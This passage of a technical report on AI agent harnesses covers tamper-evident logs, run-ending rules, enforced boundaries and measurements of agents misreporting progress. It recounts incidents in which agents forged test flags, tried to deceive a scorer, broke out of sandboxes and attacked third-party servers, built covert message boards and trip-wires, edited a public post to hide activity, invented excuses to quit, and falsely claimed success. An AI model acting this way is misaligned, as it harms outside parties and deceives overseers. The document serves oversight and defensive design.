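Keeping the text separate from the hash chain also lets a company delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the row hashes cover digests of the content and the decisions, but not the encrypted content, so the chain still passes the check after the operator erases old content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The airline could delete a customer's messages and still prove that its agent requested a refund at 09:14:13.

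These checks don't show whether an entry is true. In the four-entry example, entry 3 contains a false statement, yet its hash is correct. If a faulty connector had turned the payment service's timeout into "ok" before the harness wrote entry 2, the chain would have preserved "ok" just as securely. A chain that matches its anchor supports only the conclusion that these are the entries the log writer committed, in this order, up to the time of the anchor.

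### A second source

An investigator needs evidence from outside the harness to find a false entry. For the refund, the payment service's request log is an obvious candidate. If it contains one request at 09:14:13 and no payment, it agrees with the transcript and contradicts the agent's message. If it contains no request, either the call got lost on the way or the harness logged a call it never sent. If it contains two requests, the harness's record may have a gap, or another agent may have been working on the same booking. This comparison helps find both gaps and false entries, provided the clocks are close enough or the logs share an identifier.

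Many deployers already have such a source. AWS recommends CloudTrail, its record of calls to Amazon's own services, as a complement to the agent's log. A network gateway or a database log can serve a similar purpose. How independent these sources are depends on how they are set up. A copy of the harness's log has the same gaps as the original, even if another company stores it. A deployer can test for independence by asking whether a single setting, stolen credential or crash could disable both sources. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, for example, a single flag disabled both the filter and the list of what it had caught.

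The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, first detected unsanctioned actions by agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises through network traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise, with internet access deliberately open. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The activity began on July 25, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, so the transcripts had not alerted anyone. On July 28, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and the evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes. The network data could not have shown that an agent was using invented identities to press a software maintainer for approval. AISI established that by reviewing all the runs with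 automated scanning and expert reading.

According to AISI, the agent in this incident had proposed a code change to a public software project, and after a public challenge it "edited its earlier activity to appear harmless". NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by a security company, likewise describes the edit of a post. VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet, reported that the model altered its old activity log, but AISI's account does not say that the agent changed the institute's own transcripts. The incident is therefore evidence that an agent may revise a public record it controls, which is worrying, but not that it tampered with a protected log.

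It also shows that outside sources can be altered. Anyone who read the public page after the edit would have seen a harmless-looking version. An investigator should save a dated copy of outside records early and compare it with the harness's transcript, which may contain the edit itself. The comparison can reveal changes to either record.

### Planting known events

A deployer can measure gaps directly by planting known events and counting how many reach the log. The airline could create test bookings with marked references and have its agent attempt refunds on them. It should keep the list of planted events outside the logging system, so that a logging fault can't remove an event from both the list and the log. The share of planted events that appears in the log estimates *coverage*, the proportion of relevant activity that the log contains.

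The events should include refunds that succeed, refunds that time out, and refunds that the harness refuses because they exceed the agent's limit. A few events should trigger whatever filter raises alerts, because Anthropic's gap affected exactly that traffic. The tester should also kill the harness halfway through some calls. For each event that appears in the log, the tester compares the time, arguments and result with the list, because a log can contain every refund call and still wrongly record timeouts as "ok".

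Each route needs its own set of planted events, counted separately. Suppose customers start 95 per cent of the airline's runs through the website, and staff start the rest from an internal console that logs nothing. If the airline plants 100 events in proportion to traffic, 95 appear in the log, and the missing five look like a small random loss. If it plants 60 on each route, it finds all 60 from the website and none from the console, which shows that the console isn't logging.

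Sixty events are also enough for a perfect result to be fairly strong evidence that the route loses less than 5 per cent of its events. A route that lost 5 per cent at random would deliver all 60 with a probability of 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. To show that the loss is below 1 per cent, the airline would need about 300 events without a miss. These figures assume that losses are independent, which is false if the log fails for ten minutes every night, so the tester should spread the events over the day and week.

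The same exercise can test the protection against alteration. The tester edits one planted entry in a copy of the log, removes an entry from the middle, and cuts off the last ten entries, running the checking program against the anchored hash after each change. All three changes should cause an alarm. If only the first two do, the program is probably checking the chain without comparing its final hash with the anchored one.

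Planted events measure accidental loss on the routes the tester thought of. They can't be used to estimate what is lost when an agent finds an unknown route or interferes with the log, so the deployer still depends on network records and restricted access for those cases. They would have a good chance of catching a flag that disables recording on a whole platform, if the test included that platform. The airline should repeat the test after every change to its harness or settings, and at fixed intervals in between, because a setting can change without the logging team knowing.

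## Writing the rules for when a run ends

In the refund run, the harness recorded "completed" as soon as the model replied without calling a tool. Better finish rules define several ways for a run to end and give each its own status, so a reader can tell from the transcript's last line what to check.

### Five exits

| Exit | Condition | Who decides | Terminal status | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
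| Success | The agent claims completion and the environment state agrees | The agent claims, the harness checks | Verified success | The harness skips the check |
| Impossible task | The agent gives a reason why it can't finish with its tools and permissions | The agent declares, the harness or a person reviews | Declared impossible | The exit is missing or broken, or the agent uses it to avoid hard work |
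| Budget | Turns, time, money or retries have run out | The harness | Budget exhausted | There is no limit, or the status hides what the agent had already reported |
| Boundary | The agent requests a forbidden action | The harness | Boundary reached | The boundary exists only in the prompt, or nobody defined it |
| Outside stop | An operator or an alarm sends a stop signal | A person, or a rule that person set | Stopped from outside | Nobody is sure who may stop the run, or the loop ends but its side effects continue |

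Each status should have only one meaning. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, uses the status FINISHED for a completed task and STUCK for an agent that is looping or unable to proceed. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang et al.), which examines the source code of several agent programs, reports that OpenHands records FINISHED whenever the model replies with text and no tool call. An agent that replies with only text halfway through a repair therefore gets the same status as one that completed it.

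Transcripts may not show why a run ended. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a large fraction of the agents in OpenAI's July incident stopped simultaneously around the start of July 12. Even with the transcripts, the investigators do not know why. A time limit, a crash or an operator's signal could each produce that pattern, so a terminal status should distinguish these causes.

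### Which status takes precedence

Two or more conditions can hold at once. Let S stand for a stop signal, B for a forbidden request, C for a completion claim, V for a check that confirms the claim, I for a declaration that the task is impossible, and X for an exhausted budget. The harness applies the first line that is true:

```
S               ->  stopped from outside
B               ->  boundary reached
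C and V         ->  verified success
I               ->  declared impossible
X               ->  budget exhausted
none of these   ->  continue
```

The stop signal comes first because an operator may have information that the harness lacks. A crossed boundary outranks success so that an agent can't earn "verified success" by issuing a refund with an employee's login. Success outranks an exhausted budget because an agent may finish on its last permitted turn. A declaration of impossibility also outranks an exhausted budget, because an operator can learn what to repair from "the payment service is down" but not from "out of turns". The closing record should still list every condition that held, since the status can include only one.

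If a claim fails its check and no other condition holds, it matches none of the first five lines. The harness then gives the agent the result of the check and lets it continue.

If the harness ends the run as soon as the agent reaches a budget limit, the agent can't explain what remains undone. LiveKit Agents, a toolkit for voice agents, avoids this by forbidding further tool calls once the agent reaches the limit on tool steps, so the model has to reply in words. The airline could likewise allow a closing turn in which the agent can only report or declare the task impossible, and treat X as true after that turn.

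Suppose the airline permits two retries of a refund call, which makes three calls in all. The harness reads the payment ledger after every failed call and every completion claim, and holds back any message to the customer until the check is done. From the false claim onwards, the $686 run would now look like this:

```
09:14:52  model_text    "... $686 has been refunded."
09:14:53  ledger_check  refunds=0        C but not V: continue
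09:14:57  refund_card   retry 1 of 2
09:15:27  tool_result   error=timeout
09:15:28  ledger_check  refunds=0
09:15:32  refund_card   retry 2 of 2
09:16:02  tool_result   error=timeout
09:16:03  ledger_check  refunds=0        retries used: closing turn
09:16:08  declare       "payment service timed out three times"
09:16:08  run_end       status=declared_impossible  also=budget_exhausted
```

Both I and X hold when the run ends, and I takes precedence. "Impossible" means impossible with the tools the agent had at the time, and a member of staff might well succeed later. If the agent had repeated in its closing turn that the refund had gone through, the ledger would have contradicted the claim and the status would have been "budget exhausted". If the first retry had worked, the ledger would have shown one refund, and the agent's next claim would have ended the run as a verified success.

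Other endings depend on the top two lines. If the agent tries an employee's login for the second retry, the harness refuses the call and records "boundary reached". If a supervisor stops the run at 09:15:10, the first retry is still open and the money may still move, so someone has to check the ledger again later. Retries carry a similar risk because a payment may go through even when the call times out, so three calls could send the customer $2,058. If the payment service supports it, the harness should attach the same identifier to all three calls so that the service treats them as one refund.

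### Ending too early or too late

Researchers who classify agent failures have names for runs that end at the wrong time. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) define *premature termination* as stopping before the task is fully complete, and *termination miss* as continuing to execute steps after it is complete. They class both as control-flow failures, along with the *step loop*, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without justification. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived 36 types of exception from a review of 55 studies. Their list includes "Stopping Too Early", which they say can arise while an agent plans or acts, but it has no entry for continuing after the work is done.

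Wang and colleagues took 336 recorded runs and worked out where each would have ended under a rule that followed the model's own progress markers. Eight would have stopped because the model falsely claimed to be finished, and 62 because it had left out a required marker. There were no cases of missed termination, where a run finishes its work without signalling it. This may be more common elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space and sometimes keep acting after reaching their goal.

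Bi and colleagues define a missed termination on the assumption that the task can be completed. An agent may also continue after its task has become impossible, after it has crossed a boundary, or after somebody should have stopped it. These runs, which include the worst incidents of 2026, should also count as missed terminations because the agent continued after an exit condition was met.

### Who should decide that the work is done

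Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 normally rely on the model to signal when to stop. Three (LlamaIndex Workflows, Semantic Kernel and Dify) use the software's own state to determine when a run ends. The documentation for the remaining framework, CrewAI, describes a cap on iterations but not how a run normally ends. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover different parts of the field, so the count is not an estimate for all agent software.

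A model can signal that it has finished in three main ways. CAMEL, a framework for groups of agents, searches the model's message for a fixed phrase that means the task is done. The toolkits from OpenAI and Anthropic treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the run. Hugging Face's smolagents gives the model a tool for delivering its final answer. A model can omit the phrase, and a reply without a tool call may be a question or a remark. A final-answer tool is the clearest signal, because the model has to choose to call it and the harness can require a reason as one of its arguments.

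Many frameworks add a cap on steps or iterations as a backstop, but the defaults vary widely. Semantic Kernel stops after 5 iterations, Vercel's toolkit after 20 steps and OpenHands after 500. Of these endings, only a cap guarantees that the run will stop. When Hou and colleagues (cited by Wang and colleagues) analysed 6,549 agent repositories for endless loops, they did not count an exit that depends on the model as a bound.

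Wang and colleagues compared finish rules by running eight models on 12 scripted two-step tasks, six times each, under four configurations, for 576 runs per configuration. They judged success from the environment state. In the first configuration, the model had to end each reply with a marker naming the current stage of the task, and the harness ended the run if the marker was missing or declared the task complete. In the second, a reply without a tool call returned control to a simulated user. In the last two, the harness checked the environment to see whether both steps were done and, if not, told the model to continue. Only one of these two also told the model to use default values for any missing details, which the simulated user allowed in the first two configurations.

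| Rule | Both steps done | Ended on a missing marker | Ended on a false "completed" | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage marker from the model | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| No tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Harness decides, no permission to use defaults | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Harness decides, with permission | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

The few remaining runs reached a turn limit or failed for technical reasons. Under the marker rule, a missing marker ended far more runs than a false claim did. When the marker was missing, the agent had not said it was finished, but the harness ended the run anyway, so the rule caused the premature termination as much as the model did. The effect varied greatly between models. One model lost 69 of its 72 runs to missing markers and gained 68 percentage points when the rule changed to "no tool call", while another did 25 points worse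 after the same change.

The stalls, by contrast, happened because the agent spoke when it should have acted, and the simulated user had nothing to add. A harness needs to distinguish a stall from a real question to a customer, which is a pause with its own time limit, although the agent has not finished in either case.

The best result came from a harness that decided for itself when a run had ended, but the table does not show that this design is always better. Without permission to use defaults, the harness-decided version completed no more tasks than the marker rule, and adding that permission to the wording added 40.3 points. The comparison between the first two rows is also imperfect, because only the marker version included the reporting instructions. The replay of 336 recorded runs isolates the rule better because the transcripts were identical. In that replay, letting the harness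 decide raised the number of correct endings from 114 to 164.

A harness should therefore decide whether a run is finished wherever it can read the result itself, as it can with a ledger or a calendar. It should also tell the agent what remains to be done and what the agent may assume. For a task such as summarising a body of research, the harness may have only the agent's signal that it has finished, and the accuracy of that signal varies with the stage of the task. An accurate status would then be "claimed, not verified".

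### Why an agent needs an exit from an impossible task

In ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test in OpenAI's July incident, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and bring back a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the vulnerabilities do not allow a break-in. The test's developers did not intend to include these, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability will work.

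METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The agent that set up the main message board began by asking for help with one. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to generate the flags without any break-in. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face came from this search and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already very confident that their task was impossible, but the scorer required a flag, which a correct report that the task could not be done would not have supplied.

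The pattern had appeared two months earlier, on May 8, when an agent in training at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent reasoned at length and then tried to compromise Artifactory, the internal package server, to reach the internet. Four days later, another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload it.

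These cases link impossible tasks to cheating, but they don't show what the same agents would have done with a working way to end the run. The fourth incident in Anthropic's assessment comes closer, because the model, an early Claude Opus 4.6, tried to quit. It had made its target unreachable by giving it an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's evaluation harness was misconfigured. According to Anthropic, the model tried to give up seven more times during the run, which confirms the press reports of eight attempts.

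Between those attempts, the model looked for another route to the target. It found a way onto the internet and reached a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It used a password from a file on that machine to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when its tokens ran out, so a status of "budget exhausted" would have been accurate, but it would have left out the more useful fact that the model had repeatedly tried to stop.

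Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the other three, largely because of those attempts. The model is still partly to blame. It never questioned whether it had authority to attack the machines it found, and it considered that they might belong to an unrelated party in only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages. But if the first abort command had worked, the run would have ended before the break-in.

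Anthropic also tested an exit option on the internal research model from another of the incidents. That model's target machine was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down in the middle of the task. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end it without penalty, using a command and a valid justification, if a failure in the environment made the task impossible. The model took the exit within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered that its target was down. It left within ten turns in only 40 per cent of the replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet around it was real. The test covers one model and one transcript, but it suggests that an exit works best as soon as the obstacle appears. The harness could also have checked at intervals that the target still existed and ended the run when it did not.

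### Does an easy exit invite giving up?

An agent that is allowed to declare a task impossible might do so whenever the task is merely hard. Anthropic found some behaviour of this kind when it used a classifier to search the training of Claude Mythos 5 for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 18.6 per cent of the flagged episodes, the model had invented an excuse to give up. The classifier flagged between 1.7 and 3.4 per cent of training episodes, depending on the stage, so such excuses appeared in well under 1 per cent of all training episodes.

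Worry about laziness also affected which model Anthropic released. The company had built training exercises with an impossible task, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Weak evidence suggested that a few early exercises of this kind, meant to teach appropriate limits, made the model lazier. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without, and its employees found the second much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, which later published the malicious software package. It now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. It no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness, and it believes their absence probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. The second version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions, so the exercises may not account for all the differences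 between the two versions.

The arithmetic still supports the objection. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, and that an agent declares 90 per cent of those impossible, along with 4 per cent of the others. It makes 45 correct declarations and 38 wrong ones, so nearly half of its declarations are wrong even though it rarely abandons a task it could finish. A harness that accepts every declaration would end those 38 runs too early.

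The remedy is to make the exit easy to use but check the agent's reason for using it. If the agent reports that the target does not respond, the harness can test this within seconds and send the agent back to work if the target does respond. A person can review the reasons that software can't test. The agent should lose nothing by honestly declaring that it can't succeed, because otherwise it has an incentive to keep trying until its budget runs out. Developers can test the agent on a mix of solvable and known impossible tasks to measure how often it gives up without cause and how often it fails to use the exit when it should. Anthropic has added a task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests to measure how a model behaves when it can't succeed.

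### Boundaries that the harness enforces

A prompt can tell an agent which systems are off limits, but the instruction may lose its effect as the run continues. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40 per cent when three turns did. The original prompts in the four incidents did not define which systems were in scope.

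The harness should therefore compare each tool call with the boundary before executing it, and either block a call that crosses it and let the agent continue, or end the run. The "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does the first. It blocks a dangerous action, tells the agent why, and asks the user what to do after three consecutive blocks. Anthropic applied this filter to the incident transcripts and found that it would have blocked 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's actions. In limited replays, that model generally gave up its attack on the real target after a block. The filter would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar again. It would have blocked only 7 per cent of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like an ordinary security exercise.

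Refusing the action is enough when an agent may have made an innocent mistake. If the airline's agent requests a refund of $868 instead of $686, the harness can reject the amount and let the agent correct it. An attempt to use someone else's login should end the run, because another turn would give the agent a chance to find a way around the block. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its isolated environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

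### Stopping a run from outside

Sometimes the harness does not detect that a run should end, and a person has to intervene. OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator credentials for Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network ports being probed in the research environment. The staff who responded traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and saw that it was using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

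The agents continued for another week. Their heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable late on July 4, and a second alert followed on July 5. This time, responders found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could execute commands. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable paths and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board. On July 8, agents built a new one out of directory names and reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and 22 days after the first alert.

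OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents later used a separate vulnerability that nobody at OpenAI knew about. But someone would have had to decide whether the tests could safely restart, a week before an outage forced that decision.

The June 27 advice was to let the run continue by default. A written rule can reverse that default for a short list of findings, such as that an agent has crossed a network boundary or is communicating with agents it should not be able to reach. The on-call engineer would stop the run once they confirmed the finding, and it could continue only if a named person who doesn't depend on the test results approved. This loses some computing time when the finding turns out to be harmless.

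Stopping a run also has to cover anything the agent set up outside its loop. METR describes "trip-wires" that agents set up to send information to the message board after their runs had ended. The unauthorised account that OpenAI found on July 5 could also outlast the agent that created it. Whoever stops a run should revoke its credentials, end the processes it started and look for accounts or scheduled jobs it left behind.

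Restarting a run needs its own condition. OpenAI fixed the server's known weaknesses before July 7, but the agents could still leave traces for one another on a shared server. A stricter rule would have required staff to explain how the agents had communicated, and to test that they no longer could, before starting the next run.

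## How agents misreport progress and completion

A harness that can't check a task's result has to rely on the agent's report, which may be missing, out of date or false. Even a harness that can check the result, for example by reading a payment ledger, may not do so until the agent reports that it has finished. People also read progress reports during a run, for instance to decide whether they can safely stop it.

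### What each label requires

The transcript and the ledger give a reviewer enough evidence to call the agent's message about the $686 refund a false success, but not enough to call it a mistake or a lie.

| Label | What the agent did | Evidence needed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Gave no report where a rule required one | The rule, and a complete log of that moment | The harness lost the report or couldn't parse it |
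| Wrong stage report | Named a stage that the task was not in | Environment state at the time of the report, and a definition of each stage | The agent and the reviewer define the stages differently |
| False success | Claimed to have completed an unfinished task | The claim, the task's requirements, and the environment state when the run ended | The reviewer looked in the wrong system, or before a delayed change arrived |
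| Deliberate deception | Gave a false report in order to mislead | Proof that the report was false, plus signs that the agent had the correct information and used it | The agent lost or misread the information |

Deception is the hardest label to justify, because the model may have misread the timeout message even if it was still in the input. The case for deception would be stronger if the agent had just sent a colleague's agent the message "refund for K7Q2ZD failed, please retry" and then told the customer that the refund had gone through. It is much harder to explain this as an error, because the agent would have used the correct information in one message and contradicted it in the next. The case would be even stronger if the agent had also removed the failed call from a shared task list.

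A reviewer who can't find evidence of this kind should label the report "false success" without assigning a cause. The customer hasn't received the refund either way, and the airline can correct it without knowing why the agent misreported it.

### False success in customer service

Advani measured false success with tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which software checks the final state of the systems involved. The runs came from a public leaderboard and covered eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 9,876 runs, 1,730 did not end in the state the task required.

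Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. One set of text patterns matched claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and a second set matched admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed". Advani counted a run as a false success if its last message matched only the first set, as an honest failure if it matched only the second, and as ambiguous if it matched both or neither.

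| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The 36 per cent in the bottom row is 616 runs. To test the labels, human annotators read 200 of the failed runs in full, half from each of the two main groups, and agreed with the patterns on 91.5 per cent of them. They confirmed 92 of the 100 false successes. Most disagreements were over messages that mixed a claim with a hedge.

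The patterns can still mislabel a run, because they test the wording of a message and the result of the whole task separately. Suppose an agent cancels a ticket against the airline's policy, then writes "your booking has been cancelled". The run fails because the database is in the wrong state, but the message is true. Annotators who saw the whole run should have caught many of these cases, so these cases are probably a minority. The patterns can also err in the other direction, by counting an agent that stops at "shall I proceed?" as an honest failure when it has admitted nothing. If every ambiguous run were a false success, the overall share would rise from 36 to 56 per cent.

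These percentages describe failed runs, but an operator reading a completion claim doesn't yet know whether the run failed, so the share of claims that are false is more useful. If every successful run also ended with a claim, about one claim in nine was false in the airline domain, one in eight in retail and one in 240 in telecom. The false claims are easy to miss because most claims were true.

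The telecom figure may be lower because the simulated customer also controls a phone and can discover that it still doesn't work, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the systems involved. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one domain worked this way and it had only 15 false successes. Frequent hand-offs to human staff would also lower the figure, because the patterns count a hand-off as an honest failure.

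The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models than between domains. It was 13 per cent for GPT-5.2, roughly 30 to 35 per cent for the two Anthropic models, and 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. A model with a lower share can still make more false claims if it fails more often. Over 1,000 runs, a model that fails 300 and misreports a fifth of those failures makes 60 false claims, while one that fails 100 and misreports half of them makes 50.

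### An older result without the wording problem

Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. When the agent finishes, it writes a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check what it changed, so the label doesn't depend on the agent's choice of words.

Four agent designs produced the 8,190 available runs. Two never wrote "fail" in any run, so Advani excluded them, along with runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. That left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. In 1,425 of them, or 75.8 per cent, the agent wrote "success". According to the paper's counts, the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71 per cent of those success reports were false.

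These numbers come from GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are much older than the models in the customer-service runs. The tasks were different as well, so comparing 75.8 with 36 per cent would be weak evidence of whether agents have improved. The result shows that false success can occur without conversation, and that a structured status field doesn't prevent it. The two designs that Advani left out also illustrate a fault that any developer can check for. If an agent has never written "fail" in thousands of runs, its reports of "success" don't help distinguish completed tasks from failed ones.

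Among failed runs with a status, the share that falsely claimed success was unexpectedly higher on the easiest tasks (88.2 per cent) than on the hardest (70.1 per cent). On easy tasks, agents that wrongly claimed success made an average of 23 calls, while those that reported failure made 37. An operator who reviews only the difficult jobs would therefore miss many false claims.

### Comparing each progress report with the true stage

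False success concerns only the end of a run. Wang and colleagues tested models' reports throughout the run, using the telecom tasks from the same benchmark. They told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: `NEEDS_INFO` while it was gathering information, `READY` when it was about to act but had not yet changed anything, `POST_OBS` when it had changed something but work remained, and `COMPLETED` when no work remained.

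To find the correct tag for a message, their software replays the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reads the resulting state. In the refund run, a replay up to line 05 would show a cancelled booking and no refund, so the correct tag would be `POST_OBS`. The environment can't show whether an agent still needs information, so the software accepts either `NEEDS_INFO` or `READY` for messages before the first change.

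In 20 of the 114 tasks, the agent has to transfer the customer to a human. An early version of the completion rule checked only the state of the phone and the account, so it counted these tasks as complete from the first turn. Wang and colleagues found the error in an audit and added the transfer to the rule. Developers can catch this kind of error by testing a rule on the opening state of each task, where it should never return "completed".

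Eleven models ran the full set of tasks. Seven of them tagged at least 93 per cent of the messages that required a tag, while the other four tagged about 10 per cent or fewer. The table gives the percentage of correct tags for five of those seven.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unwrapped | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
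| GPT-6 Astra, unwrapped | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were accurate at the start and end of the task but almost always wrong in between. Claude Sonnet 5 was also weak mid-task, where its accuracy fell from 30.5 per cent in the first fifth of that period to 5.1 per cent in the last. Claude Opus 5, which ran 106 of the tasks under comparable conditions, was closer to the newer models in the table, with accuracy of 94.7 per cent mid-task and 63.6 per cent after completion. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, because the models ran with different reasoning settings. Some of the figures are also based on few messages, such as GPT-4.1's result after completion, which is based on 36.

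Most of the mid-task errors understated progress. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong tags named a stage that the task had already passed, and the rest marked the task complete too early. Understated progress can mislead an operator who wants to stop a run. If the airline's agent reports "ready to act" after it has cancelled the booking, the operator may stop it believing that nothing has changed, which leaves the customer with neither a flight nor a refund.

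Errors also clustered in particular runs. In 67 per cent of GPT-4.1's runs with at least two mid-task reports, every mid-task report was wrong. Several consistent reports from one run are therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. Successful runs can also contain wrong reports. GPT-5.5 completed one task after tagging both of its mid-task messages `READY`.

### When the parser causes the failure

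The scores marked "unwrapped" in the table differ greatly from those under the original parser. GPT-6 Astra put all 1,091 of its tagged replies inside JSON, so the original parser rejected every one and the model scored zero at all three stages. When Wang and colleagues removed the JSON wrapper and applied the same tag parser to the text inside, the scores became 99.6, 100.0 and 48.1 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies, and unwrapping them raised its mid-task score from 28.6 to 42.3 per cent.

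Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things. Astra's strict score is zero because a harness with the original parser would have received no report it could act on. The unwrapped scores measure whether the text contained the right stage. Wang and colleagues treat unwrapping as a diagnostic and keep the strict score as the measure of compliance, since the instructions asked for a tag at the very end of the message.

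If the log had stored only the parsed tag, Astra would have seemed never to report. Wang and colleagues could tell otherwise because they had kept the raw replies. The airline should also keep raw replies, and should record parsing failures separately from missing reports. Otherwise, if a model upgrade changes the reply format, the model could seem to have suddenly stopped reporting progress.

### Different ideas of completion

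Astra tagged 48.1 per cent of the points after completion correctly, and unwrapping doesn't explain its errors there, which all named an earlier stage. It never reported completion at the 18 points after it had transferred a customer to a human, although the benchmark counted the task as done at all of them. It also didn't report it at 42 other points, where the environment met the goal but the customer had not yet said that the problem was solved. It was correct at 65 of the remaining 75 points.

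This pattern fits an agent that takes "completed" to mean that the customer's problem is solved, which a hand-off doesn't achieve. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and the association may have another cause. They also identified customers' confirmations by keywords such as "works" and "thanks". But if this explanation is right, the mismatch between the agent's reports and the benchmark's results was more about the definition of "completed" than about the facts. Waiting for the customer to say that the phone works is arguably the better practice for a help desk.

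The harm from each type of error depends on what the harness does with the report. A late `COMPLETED` may use up an extra turn or two, or a whole budget if the customer never replies. A premature one can close a case before the work is done. A developer should therefore tell the agent which event marks completion, and count early and late reports separately.

### Missing reports in scripted tasks

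In ordinary conversations, when a model should report its stage depends on how the dialogue unfolds. Wang and colleagues built a second test, StageIF, to control this timing. It contains 12 scripted scenarios, each stopped at five points with a fixed history. The model should report a stage at four of these points, and at the other it should call a tool and report nothing.

One scenario asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script stops after the meeting has been moved but before the participants have been notified, and the agent must report that work remains. It can fail by sending the notifications without a report, writing to the user without a tag, writing a malformed tag, or reporting the task as completed. The scoring software checks for these failures in that order, so each reply receives only one label.

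The models again reported less reliably while work remained. For six of the seven models in the main comparison, the share of correct reports was 29 to 89 percentage points lower at unfinished stages than at completion. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reported correctly 97.9 per cent of the time when the work was complete, but only 2.9 per cent of the time when it had finished one of two steps. The seventh model, GPT-5.5, showed no clear difference between unfinished stages and completion.

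In the telecom conversations, most errors by models that usually reported were wrong tags. In StageIF, however, the models mainly left the report out or called the next tool instead, and wrong tags accounted for less than 14 per cent of replies at any stage. A developer who measures only the accuracy of the reports that arrive would miss most of the StageIF failures.

Wang and colleagues found that giving the model the correct stage in its input closed at most about a sixth of the gap for the six affected models, so ignorance of the stage doesn't explain most of the missing reports. A reminder placed just before the reply helped by at most 9.3 percentage points. When the models only had to add a marker to the final reply, they produced the required format in 99.0 per cent of cases. The difficulty seems to be reporting repeatedly during the work, although the tests don't establish why.

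After reporting completion, most of the models also added another report where the rules forbade one, with false-alarm rates of 90 to 100 per cent. A harness that treats each `COMPLETED` as a new event might send the customer two confirmations.

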